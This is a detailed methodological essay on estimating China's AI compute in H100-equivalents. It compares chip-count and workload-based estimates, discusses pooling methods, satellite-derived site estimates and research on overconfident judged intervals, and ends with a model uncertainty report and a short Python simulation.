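An analyst can decide how to report a doubtful category by asking whether complete records would settle the question. Complete records would show how many chips Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, so an analyst without them should report that number as a range. Whether rented chips are part of "China's compute" is a matter of definition, so the analyst should publish one total with them and another without.

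The table applies this to ChinaTalk's figures. The chip ranges assume errors in the sources are independent. The workload ranges allow for Corvino's ranges for both utilisation rates and enterprise use.

| What the total counts | Central estimate (million H100e) | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | 1.8 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Chips in China and chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 2.2–4.0 |
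| Chips needed for all listed workloads | 2.8 | 1.5–5.1 |
| The same, without recommendations | 2.5 | 1.4–4.6 |
| The same, without recommendations, surveillance, military and industrial uses | 2.1 | 1.2–3.8 |

Merging the rows into one wide interval would hide the category choice from readers, who may care about only one row. An official considering limits on overseas rentals needs the difference between the first two rows. ChinaTalk mixes categories slightly by including a pending Alibaba order for AMD chips in its range for legal imports. That range should reflect only uncertainty about past sales, and the order should go in a separate total for a later date.

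Percentage increases also depend on which chips the baseline includes. King says that a million rented H100e would increase the compute available to China by at least 80%, which implies that China had no more than about 1.3 million without them. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e in China, which would make the increase 56%. Excluding smuggled chips from ChinaTalk's total would explain most of the difference.

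## Do separate estimates agree, and what does agreement show?

Before rounding, Aqib Zakaria's chip count for ChinaTalk comes to 2,842,000 H100e and Nick Corvino's workload count to 2,790,000, less than 2% apart. The two worked independently and compared numbers only after they had finished. Zakaria takes the match as a sign that they may be on the right track. Corvino offered his count as a check on the other one, but he is warier and allows that both could be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize". (Probabilities, pooled intervals and conversions below are calculations for this reference from published figures, unless the text credits them to a source. They assume lognormal distributions.)

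The reason to take the match seriously is that the two methods have little in common. Zakaria used sales records, court cases and tender documents, while Corvino used counts of users, tokens and training hours. An undetected smuggling route would make only the chip count too low, while an army's unknown use of AI would make only the workload count too low. If both totals are badly wrong, errors from unrelated sources must have come out the same size.

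### The two totals count different chips

The chip count includes 1,026,000 H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, Corvino reaches his workload count of 2.8 million H100e by dividing 558,000 H100e by a share of every chip that China "has ever purchased". That definition excludes rented chips, so his total should be compared with the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counts inside China, which it exceeds by 54%.

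However, Corvino lists what Chinese companies and their users need wherever the work runs, and some of it runs in Malaysia. If rented chips did 36% of the work, which is their share of Zakaria's total, Corvino's figure for purchased chips would fall to 1.8 million and the two estimates would match again.

But companies that pay by the hour have little reason to leave most of their rented chips idle. Corvino's list amounts to about 271,000 H100e in use at any moment, including training. The rented chips alone could do all of that work if they were busy just over a quarter of the time, which would leave the 1.8 million in China idle. So although the totals match, either Corvino's list is much too short or Zakaria's figure for rentals is much too high.

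Corvino also suggests that demand estimates could help show how much compute Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. Subtracting the 1.8 million chips in China from his workload count of 2.8 million gives 1.0 million, almost exactly Zakaria's figure for rentals, but the two counts are too uncertain for the difference to mean much. The interval is 1.5–5.1 million for the workload count and 1.4–2.7 million for chips in China, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from below zero to about 3.4 million.

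The units differ too. Much of the work on Corvino's list is inference. If Zakaria had converted chips by memory bandwidth, his count would be about 4.6 million.

### How much a close match can prove

Suppose both methods are unbiased, their errors are independent, and their 90% intervals are 2.2–4.0 million for the chip count and 1.5–5.1 million for the workload count. The larger total would then exceed the smaller by at least 32% half the time, and the two would be within 2% of each other only about 4% of the time. So a match this close was unlikely even if Zakaria and Corvino did everything right, and it doesn't mean that either total is accurate to 2%.

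The match is still some evidence against a large error in just one of the methods. If one method tended to give twice the answer of the other, the chance of the totals agreeing within 2% would fall from 4% to about 1%. The match therefore favours no average difference over a factor of two by about 4 to 1, and over a factor of three by more than 30 to 1. The exact closeness adds very little, because totals that differed by 20% would still have given evidence of about 3 to 1 against a factor of two.

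Two methods that both give twice the true number are as likely to agree as two that are both right. Comparing the totals can't detect a shared error like this, so it does not support ChinaTalk's claim that both are correct to within a factor of ten. Support for that claim has to come from the evidence behind each total.

The estimates of 1.8 million and 2.8 million agree less closely, but they are compatible. Two unbiased estimates with these intervals would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time.

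### Shared assumptions and the choice of 20%

Zakaria's and Corvino's errors may not be independent, even though they kept their numbers from each other. They wrote for the same newsletter and used the same public discussion to judge what was reasonable. Both cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide, so either of them would presumably have rechecked his work if his estimate for China had been 15 million. Such checks are sensible, but they pull separate estimates towards the same expected answer.

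Corvino's choice of whole-fleet utilisation also determined whether the totals agreed. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, but only a value between 19.3% and 20.1% would put his total within 2% of Zakaria's. He says he hadn't seen Zakaria's total, and there is no reason to doubt him. But people tend to choose round numbers. If he was choosing among 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, he had a one in five chance of a match even by picking at random, and 20% was the obvious pick because it is the middle value.

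Other defensible choices would have given different totals:

- For the workload count, dividing only the chips at work by 20% gives 1.4 million. Taking the midpoint of the utilisation range differently gives 3.2 or 3.7 million instead of 2.8 million.
- For the chip count, leaving out rentals gives 1.8 million, and using Epoch AI's later figure for smuggling gives 3.05 million instead of 2.8 million.

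Pairing each of these four workload totals with each of the three chip totals gives twelve comparisons. Only the published pair agrees to within 2%, and the pair that differs most does so by a factor of 2.2.

A match would mean more if the second analyst had fixed the utilisation rate from separate data before calculating anything.

### Three ways to pool two estimates

An analyst with two estimates that agree may want to combine them into one with a narrower range. Several methods do this, and they treat disagreement differently.

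- **Mixing distributions.** In each round of a simulation, the computer picks one estimate at random and draws a value from it. Any value that either author thought possible remains possible.
- **Averaging draws.** The computer draws a value from each estimate and records the average, which narrows the interval.
- **Weighting by precision.** Each estimate gets a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard deviation on a log scale. An estimate with half the standard deviation counts four times as much. The standard deviation of the result is 1/√(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²), which is smaller than either of the originals.

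The table applies all three to the two ChinaTalk estimates. The first two rows weight the estimates equally, and the last two rows assume their errors are independent.

| Method | Pooling 2.8 and 2.8 million (90% interval) | Pooling 1.8 and 2.8 million (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing distributions | 2.8 (1.7–4.5) | 2.1 (1.4–4.5) |
| Averaging draws | 2.8 (2.1–4.1) | 2.3 (1.6–3.5) |
| Weighting by precision | 2.8 (2.2–3.7) | 2.0 (1.5–2.7) |

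In the first column, the choice of method doesn't change the median, but it changes the width of the interval from 2.8 million to 1.5 million. An analyst could therefore make the estimate look more precise by choosing the method in the last row.

Weighting by precision also gives an estimate more weight when its author underestimates the uncertainty. The chip count gets 81% of the weight if its interval is 2.2–4.0 million, but only 61% if the interval is the 1.8–4.8 million that Zakaria published.

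The narrowing depends on the two ChinaTalk estimates having independent errors, and nobody knows how correlated their errors are. If the correlation were about 0.5, the best weight for the workload count would be zero, because it would add no information to the chip count.

Pooling two estimates makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates do. ChinaTalk's would only if Corvino's total included rented chips, which his definition excludes. Averaging also dilutes a known error without removing it. If Corvino's second division counts idle chips twice, it is better to correct it than to average his result with a sounder estimate.

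Even when two estimates cover the same thing, averaging them can produce an answer that neither analyst believes. If one thinks that most of China's chips are in storage and the other thinks that most are running, it probably isn't true that half are running. Mixing the two probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities. For China's compute, it is better to report the chip count with its interval and use the workload count as a rough check.

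### Later estimates, matched by date and scope

In October 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, projected that China's AI compute would reach 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services (Авдеев, 2026, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*), the same four sources that Zakaria counted.

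IFP's estimate of 4.6 million H100e is 62% higher than Zakaria's total, mostly because his sales figures stop at the end of 2025 or earlier. IFP's figure includes about 1.0 million rented H100e, which leaves 3.6 million in China. Zakaria's estimate for China is 1.8 million. China's official AI computing capacity grew by 63% in the first nine months of 2026, and a full year of growth at that pace would raise his estimate to 3.5 million. The two estimates of chips in China therefore agree closely after adjusting for the dates.

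The rental figures agree less well. Zakaria's figure was already 1.03 million in April, and IFP's is about the same for December, rising to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. Unless rentals did not grow for most of 2026, IFP must have started from a lower figure than his, perhaps one closer to the 670,000 that King derives from reported deals. With King's figure, Zakaria's total would be 2.5 million.

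IFP's estimate for 2027 assumes that trends from before the November 2026 US rule continue. If the rule ended all the rentals and nothing replaced them, the estimate would fall from 8.8 million to 6.0 million.

Epoch AI says its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025. That is close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million, but the two are far from independent because he took his figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, and these make up 64% of his total for chips in China. Epoch AI's ownership data alone would give a much lower total. It lists about 400,000 H100e of officially sold Nvidia chips and all of Huawei's chips under Chinese customers, but lists smuggled chips under a separate owner.

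Estimates also agree on how much of China's compute comes from smuggling and rentals. IFP puts the share at 46%, Zakaria at 52%, and Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, at "almost half". Researchers on smuggling mostly work from the same few indictments and news reports, so these similar figures are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

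Two other published figures are shares of a world total. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, states that China had 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and the United States about three-quarters. The paper's own model projects the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, excluding China, so it doesn't estimate either share.

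In September 2026, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46%. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports these figures without explaining how they were calculated, and they appear to cover all kinds of computing. Including ordinary servers would explain why the American lead is only about 2 to 1 in Wu's figures, compared with more than 5 to 1 in the Carnegie paper.

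| Estimate | Date | What it covers | China's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, chip count | End of 2025, roughly | Chips in China | 1.8 million H100e |
| The same, with rentals | End of 2025, roughly | Chips in China and rented abroad | 2.8 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, implied total | End of 2025 | Chips in China | About 2 million H100e |
| IFP, reported by 정 | End of 2026 | Chips in China and rented abroad | 4.6 million H100e |
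| IFP, reported by 정 | End of 2027 | The same, on earlier trends | 8.8 million H100e |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | 2025 | Advanced AI clusters, by location | 14% of the world |
| Wu, reported by Li | September 2026 | Computing capacity, probably of all kinds | 21% of the world |

Multiplying the 14% share by the world total of 20 million H100e gives 2.8 million, which matches ChinaTalk's two totals only by coincidence. The 14% covers clusters on Chinese soil, so the right comparison is 1.8 million, and the 20 million is for a later date than the share. The 21% share gives 4.2 million, which is close to IFP's 4.6 million, but that share mixes ordinary computing with AI chips.

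Shares of known clusters also depend on whose clusters are easier to find, because the data can be very incomplete. The data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for example, is missing 80–90% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. If a dataset shows 14% for China, the true share is about 25% if the dataset is half as likely to include Chinese compute as anyone else's, and about 8% if it is twice as likely.

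### Counting from satellite images

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on its roof indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, apply this to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The study is for Epoch AI, which gives further details on its page for the site, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The calculation has several steps:

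- The campus has three zones. Cottier and Bye leave out the northern one because its roofs have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers.
- From the type, size and number of cooling units on four finished buildings in the other zones, they estimate room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
- Three of the four buildings seem to be running. Cooling fans left coloured ghosts in the images, a sign that they were turning, and one image shows what looks like water vapour above a tower.
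- Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, which gives 170 megawatts for the three buildings.
- Cottier and Bye assume that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. That makes about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the weaker 910Bs.
- At about 0.76 H100e for each 910C, the site has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

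The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, a larger ratio than for either of ChinaTalk's national totals. The images show the buildings and cooling units well enough, but the rest is inferred. If the AI buildings are full and the empty racks are elsewhere in the district, the estimate rises to about 107,000. The images don't show which chips are inside, and because Cottier and Bye fill the buildings according to Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, the result isn't an independent check on those sales.

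Comparing estimates can still expose an error. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and under the cooling model, the Horinger campus would have used 11% of them. If the model had implied a million chips there, more than Huawei had sold, either the sales estimate or the cooling model would have to be wrong.

The figure of 907,000 910Cs also shows why estimates need dates. It is 257,000 higher than Zakaria's count of 650,000, and the difference reflects either three more months of sales or a revision of the earlier figures. Those 257,000 chips are equivalent to about 195,000 H100e, or 7% of his national total.

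Converting a site's power into compute requires a factor that matches its chips. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates 864 for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Applying the Abilene ratio to Horinger would overstate its compute by about 80%.

The same difficulty affects a figure for smuggling. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI derives a figure of 1,472 watts per H100 from an American cloud company's disclosures. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts of H100s would be about 1.0 million H100e. The same power in B200s would be 1.8 million. Both numbers assume that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only computing equipment, not cooling. The lower number is about what IFP's 22% for smuggled chips implies for the end of 2026. Both are above Epoch AI's median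 estimate for smuggling through 2025, as expected if smuggling continued.

Power is more useful for testing whether chips could be where a buyer says they are. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. He writes that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres have a few hundred megawatts in total. One little-known company is unlikely to have been using so much of the country's capacity, which supports the allegation that the servers went on to China.

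China would need 22 sites the size of Horinger to reach 1.8 million H100e, and 44 to reach IFP's figure of 3.6 million for the end of 2026. Cottier and Bye searched the main data-centre hubs and examined several leading candidates, but found only two others likely to match Horinger: Huawei's campus at Wuhu and one run by VNET at Ulanqab. Three sites of that size would hold about 240,000 H100e, or 7% of the 3.6 million. The rest must be in smaller data centres or in large ones that the search missed. Photographing more data centres would narrow the national range less than if the errors in the estimates were independent, because an error in the cooling model would push all the estimates in the same direction.

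## Experiments on judged ranges and on how readers understand them

The cooling model for Huawei's campus, like most parts of a compute estimate, depends on ranges that somebody judged. Nick Corvino's 10–30% for whole-fleet utilisation is largely one person's opinion, and the 10–60% that Epoch AI uses for the share of chip smuggling that comes to light isn't much firmer. A simulation takes its author's confidence in each range at face value. Psychologists have tested that kind of confidence for decades by asking people for ranges on questions with known answers, and it usually turns out to be too high. (Totals, intervals and probabilities below are calculations for this reference from published figures, unless the text credits them to a source. They assume normal or lognormal distributions.)

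### How often judged ranges hold the truth

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People gave a low and a high figure that they were, say, 80% sure the answer lay between. The answers fell inside these ranges much less often than that, mainly because the ranges were too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

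A smaller part of the problem was that people set some ranges too wide and others too narrow, and these errors don't cancel out. If half of someone's 90% ranges are 50% too narrow and the other half are 50% too wide, the average width is right, but only 79% of the ranges contain the true value. This is because narrowing a range reduces its chance of containing the true value by more than widening it by the same amount increases that chance.

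McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in a 2008 paper, also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. That fits the 40% figure, since on a normal curve an interval that contains the true value half the time is 41% as wide as one that contains it 90% of the time.

Expertise doesn't seem to make people's ranges much more reliable. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and students at a university about both the IT industry and that university, so each group was expert in one subject and not in the other. The experts' ranges had more accurate midpoints but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as the non-experts' ranges did. Someone who knows China's data centres well will probably give a better central estimate than a newcomer, but their 90% range is probably no more likely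 to contain the true figure.

Some philosophers doubt that these tests measure overconfidence. In a co-written essay, Mandelkern points out that the result depends on how the experimenter asks for people's judgements. When people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer, they are overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones. However, people almost never appear too cautious in tests that use intervals. Soll and Klayman likewise found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers.

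This is a fair criticism of the claim that people are overconfident in general. It gives little reason to trust the ranges in compute estimates, because analysts state them in the format in which people do badly, and whole-fleet utilisation is a hard question. But it does mean that analysts can't apply a correction factor from a study of balloon flights to Corvino.

### Forecasts about AI, scored

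People give similarly narrow ranges when they guess about AI. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of the other participants an AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) found the ranges so narrow and so scattered that at most half could be right whatever happened, even though a range of 0 to 100% was certain to contain the answer.

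Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts from August 2025 and counted three outcomes inside his intervals and two outside. If these were 90% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Both forecasts that missed were too low, though. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. He attributes much of this to a single belief, that the faster progress since 2024 might not last. One wrong belief can shift several ranges at once, just as one wrong token rate shifts several categories in a workload count.

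In a survey at the start of 2025, 421 forecasters predicted results on most benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) well but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even starting from $6.4 billion and tripling it, about the fastest growth many of them considered, would have given only $19.2 billion. Estimates of China's compute also risk relying on outdated figures and underestimating growth, because much of the evidence on utilisation dates from 2024 and 2025 and token use has multiplied since.

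Compute ranges need to be wider at both ends rather than moved upwards, because forecasters have erred in both directions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In an older tournament, analysed on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated progress on compute.

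Forecasters at least find out whether they were right, but Corvino may never learn how good his range was, because nobody is likely to publish China's true whole-fleet utilisation for April 2026.

### What overconfidence does to the total

ChinaTalk gives no probability for Corvino's range of 10–30%. The table shows how the total changes with the probability assumed for that range, with his other ranges still treated as 90% intervals.

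| Chance that 10–30% holds the true utilisation | Implied 90% interval for utilisation | 90% interval for the total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12–35% | 1.5–5.1 |
| 80% | 10–40% | 1.3–5.9 |
| 60% | 7–59% | 0.9–8.4 |
| 50% | 5–76% | 0.7–10.9 |

If the range is really a 60% interval, the top of the interval for the total is about nine times the bottom, instead of 3.4 times. Widening the ranges for inference utilisation and enterprise use in the same way changes the interval for the total only to 0.9–9.0 million.

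The upper end of the last row is hard to believe, since it would give China more than half of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counted worldwide. An analyst can rule out the highest totals on that basis. This is better than narrowing the utilisation range beforehand without saying so, because readers can see which evidence excluded those totals.

Aqib Zakaria's interval for his chip count, 1.8–4.8 million H100e, looks better if his four input ranges were overconfident. If the errors are independent and each range is a true 90% interval, the result should have been 2.2–4.0 million. But if each range contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time, combining them in quadrature gives almost exactly the interval he published. He added the ends of the ranges, which was too cautious about correlation but may have made up for ranges that were too narrow. Analysts shouldn't count on this,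 because the two errors would offset each other only by luck.

### Getting better ranges

An easy way to improve judged ranges is to ask for the low and high ends separately. In the experiment that Mandelkern's essay describes, intervals from a single question contained the true value 39% of the time. Intervals built from separate low and high judgements did so 57% of the time, which is still poor. Separate questions may help because people have to look for reasons on each side. For whole-fleet utilisation, an interviewer might ask "What figure are you 95% sure it exceeds?", let the analyst think about empty halls and chips in transit, and only then ask about the high end.

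A four-step procedure did better. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic low figure, a realistic high figure and a best guess, and then said how confident they were that the truth lay in the range, without being given a confidence level to aim for. After the researchers converted the answers to 80% intervals, those intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Corvino has already done the first three steps, so asking him how confident he is in his range would remove much of the guesswork in the table above. If he said he was 70% sure that utilisation was 10–30%, the 90% interval would be about 8–48%.

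Haran, in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, presents a method in which people divide the whole range of possible values into parts and give each part a probability. It reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. With invented numbers, an analyst might fill in a form like this for whole-fleet utilisation:

| Utilisation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 15% |
| 10–20% | 35% |
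| 20–30% | 25% |
| 30–50% | 15% |
| Above 50% | 10% |

The analyst's entries on the form add up to only a 60% probability for the 10–30% range. Without the form, the analyst might have called this a "plausible range" and let readers take it for a 90% interval. The form also requires an analyst to enter a zero to rule out utilisation above 50%.

Risk analysts who use Roger Cooke's method test their experts by mixing in questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who score well. Enough facts about compute have been published to do the same. An analyst could give a 90% interval for CoreWeave's installation delay, Alibaba's chip utilisation after it began to share chips between models, or the number of Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 (1.4 million, according to the Epoch AI documentation). Ten questions would be enough to catch the usual problem, which is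 intervals that are too narrow. An analyst whose 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time would get five or fewer right in about one test in 600. If the intervals contained it only half the time, that result would occur in more than half of tests. Ten questions can't reliably distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 90%.

It also helps to ask more than one person, because one person's range leaves out disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If the same were true of whole-fleet utilisation, Corvino's range would have to be 1.4 times as wide on a log scale, and the total would run from 1.2 to 6.3 million. However, he considered figures that other people had proposed, so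 his range may already include some of the disagreement.

### What readers make of a range

An analyst who does all this may end up with a very wide interval. Many scientists and journalists assume that publishing one will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

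In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Those with the unemployment text read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw only that figure, some also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and some also saw a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between 4.52 and 4.31 could easily be chance, but the vague sentence lowered trust by a full point.

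Across the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Neither had much effect on trust in the people behind the number. The exact format made some difference. In a mock news article, van der Bles and colleagues reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000 "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)", and trust in the figure barely changed even though the top of the range was almost 13 times the bottom. When they gave the range without the central figure, or wrote "±99,000", trust fell by about half a point. Writing "an estimated 116,000" changed neither trust nor how uncertain readers thought the number was, so it didn't work as a warning.

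A larger study during the Covid pandemic mostly confirmed this. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70–80 needed hospital care. Adding "(range between 10% and 34%)" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The top of the range is 3.4 times the bottom, the same ratio as in the interval of 1.5–5.1 million H100e.

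There are exceptions. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes parallel trials in Norway and the United States. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians but had no clear effect on Americans. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, cites older studies in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of the opposite. All these studies asked members of the public about a short text. An official who has to defend an export rule might react differently to a wide range.

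### False certainty or ignored ranges

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised official agencies for publishing figures such as GDP growth as single numbers with no measure of error. He calls this "incredible certitude", and worries that governments then choose policies as if the numbers were exact. Van der Bles similarly complains in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*: "Estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes". She adds that people may react badly if they feel misled.

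The experiments give some support to the opposite worry, that readers will ignore a wide range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers didn't rate the number as any more or less uncertain. In a British follow-up by Kerr and colleagues, people who read that about 555 people a day were dying of Covid, with a "range between 439 and 698", thought the number was no more uncertain than people who saw no range did. Width may matter more when people have to act on a number. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* cites evidence that people rely more on someone else's estimate if it comes with a narrow range, which gives analysts a reason to publish narrow ranges.

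So giving a range reduces trust only slightly, but readers may not take in how wide it is. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that their readers lacked the context to judge whether a range was large or small. An analyst can supply that context by saying what the range means for a decision, for example that China might have one million H100e or eight million. I would still put Manski's worry first, because readers can go back to a published interval they ignored but can't work out one that the analyst never published.

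### "Roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million"

In ChinaTalk, Zakaria introduced the two articles on China's compute and said he hoped that together they would "provide a solid range of estimates that inform policy". ChinaTalk's summary of them later that month, in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, kept only the range between their central figures, "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million" H100e.

Even the 2.5 million doesn't quite match either article, since Corvino puts his own total at about 2.8 million and Zakaria's at about 2.7 million. The chip count, if its errors are independent, gives about a one in five chance that the true total is between 2.5 and 2.8 million, and the workload count gives about a one in eight chance. The word "roughly" probably doesn't help, since words like "around" and "estimated" did nothing to warn readers in the experiments.

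The same article describes a proposal for which the lost uncertainty would have mattered. In December 2025, before he introduced the SCALE Act, John Moolenaar suggested capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. If the United States had 72% of the world's 20 million H100e, the cap would have been about 1.4 million H100e. A reader who knew only "2.5 to 2.8 million" would conclude that China was far over the cap. If Corvino's utilisation range is a 60% interval, his workload count implies about a one in six chance that China was under the cap. The SCALE Act instead limits individual chips, which is much easier to check.

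### A model report

Here is one way to state the demand-side estimate with its uncertainty. It treats Corvino's 10–30% range as a 60% interval and allows for a factor-of-two error in his whole inference list, rather than only in enterprise use.

> China's AI workloads in early 2026 imply a stock of about 3 million H100e (90% interval about 1 to 10 million), which is too uncertain to show whether China has more or less compute than a count of its chips suggests. Most of the uncertainty comes from whole-fleet utilisation (central value 20%, with a 60% chance of being between 10% and 30%). The compute used for inference (237,000 H100e, 90% interval from half to double that) contributes less, and inference utilisation (55%, 90% interval 40–70%) contributes least. Excluding recommendation algorithms would lower the central total to 2.5 million, and also excluding surveillance, military and industrial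 uses would lower it to 2.1 million. With all uses included, the central total would be 1.4 million if the 20% describes chips at work and the calculation divides only those chips by it. The interval assumes that errors in the three inputs are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two utilisation rates, it would widen to about 0.8 to 10.6 million.

Readers who disagree with an input can change it in this short Python program:

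```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
r = 0.0  # correlation between the two utilisation rates
a, b, c = rng.standard_normal((3, 200_000))
b = r * a + np.sqrt(1 - r**2) * b

def spread(centre, low, high, z, noise):
    # z = 1.645 for a 90% interval, 0.842 for a 60% interval
    return centre * np.exp(np.log(high / low) / (2 * z) * noise)

fleet = spread(0.20, 0.10, 0.30, 0.842, a)
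inference = spread(0.55, 0.40, 0.70, 1.645, b)
running = spread(237_000, 118_500, 474_000, 1.645, c)

total = (running / inference + 128_000) / fleet
print(np.percentile(total, [5, 50, 95]))
```

It gives about 0.8, 2.8 and 9.7 million, which the report rounds. Fewer than 1 in 100 draws have a whole-fleet utilisation above 100%, which is too few to change the interval much.

Corvino links to a fuller methodology, so a determined reader can redo his calculation. But his article doesn't give a probability for each range or state which errors are correlated. The documentation for Epoch AI's estimates of AI developers' compute does both. It lists each uncertain input with its distribution and the reason for choosing it, states the correlation of 0.5 between Anthropic's spending in two years, explains what the totals include, and links to the code.

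Epoch AI also checks one method against another. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, a model based on electrical power gives 1.74 million H100e and one based on cloud spending gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 and 506,000, a much larger gap in relative terms. Epoch AI publishes both pairs of estimates with their intervals.

Epoch AI's ranges are still judgements, and it says that "there is also some guesswork involved". Its interval for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 is 145,000–298,000 H100e. If the ranges for spending and price each contained the true value only 60% of the time, the interval would widen to about 105,000–420,000 H100e. Testing Epoch AI's analysts on questions with known answers would show whether they need such a correction.

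Official guidance recommends much the same things. The Aqua Book, the British government's guide for its own analysts, calls for repeatable analysis and for analysts to identify, manage and communicate uncertainties. The UN climate panel's inventory guidelines add a quantitative standard (a 95% interval) and advice on correlated inputs. This guidance helps only if departments follow it, which DSIT did not do when it left its estimate of AI emissions unexplained.
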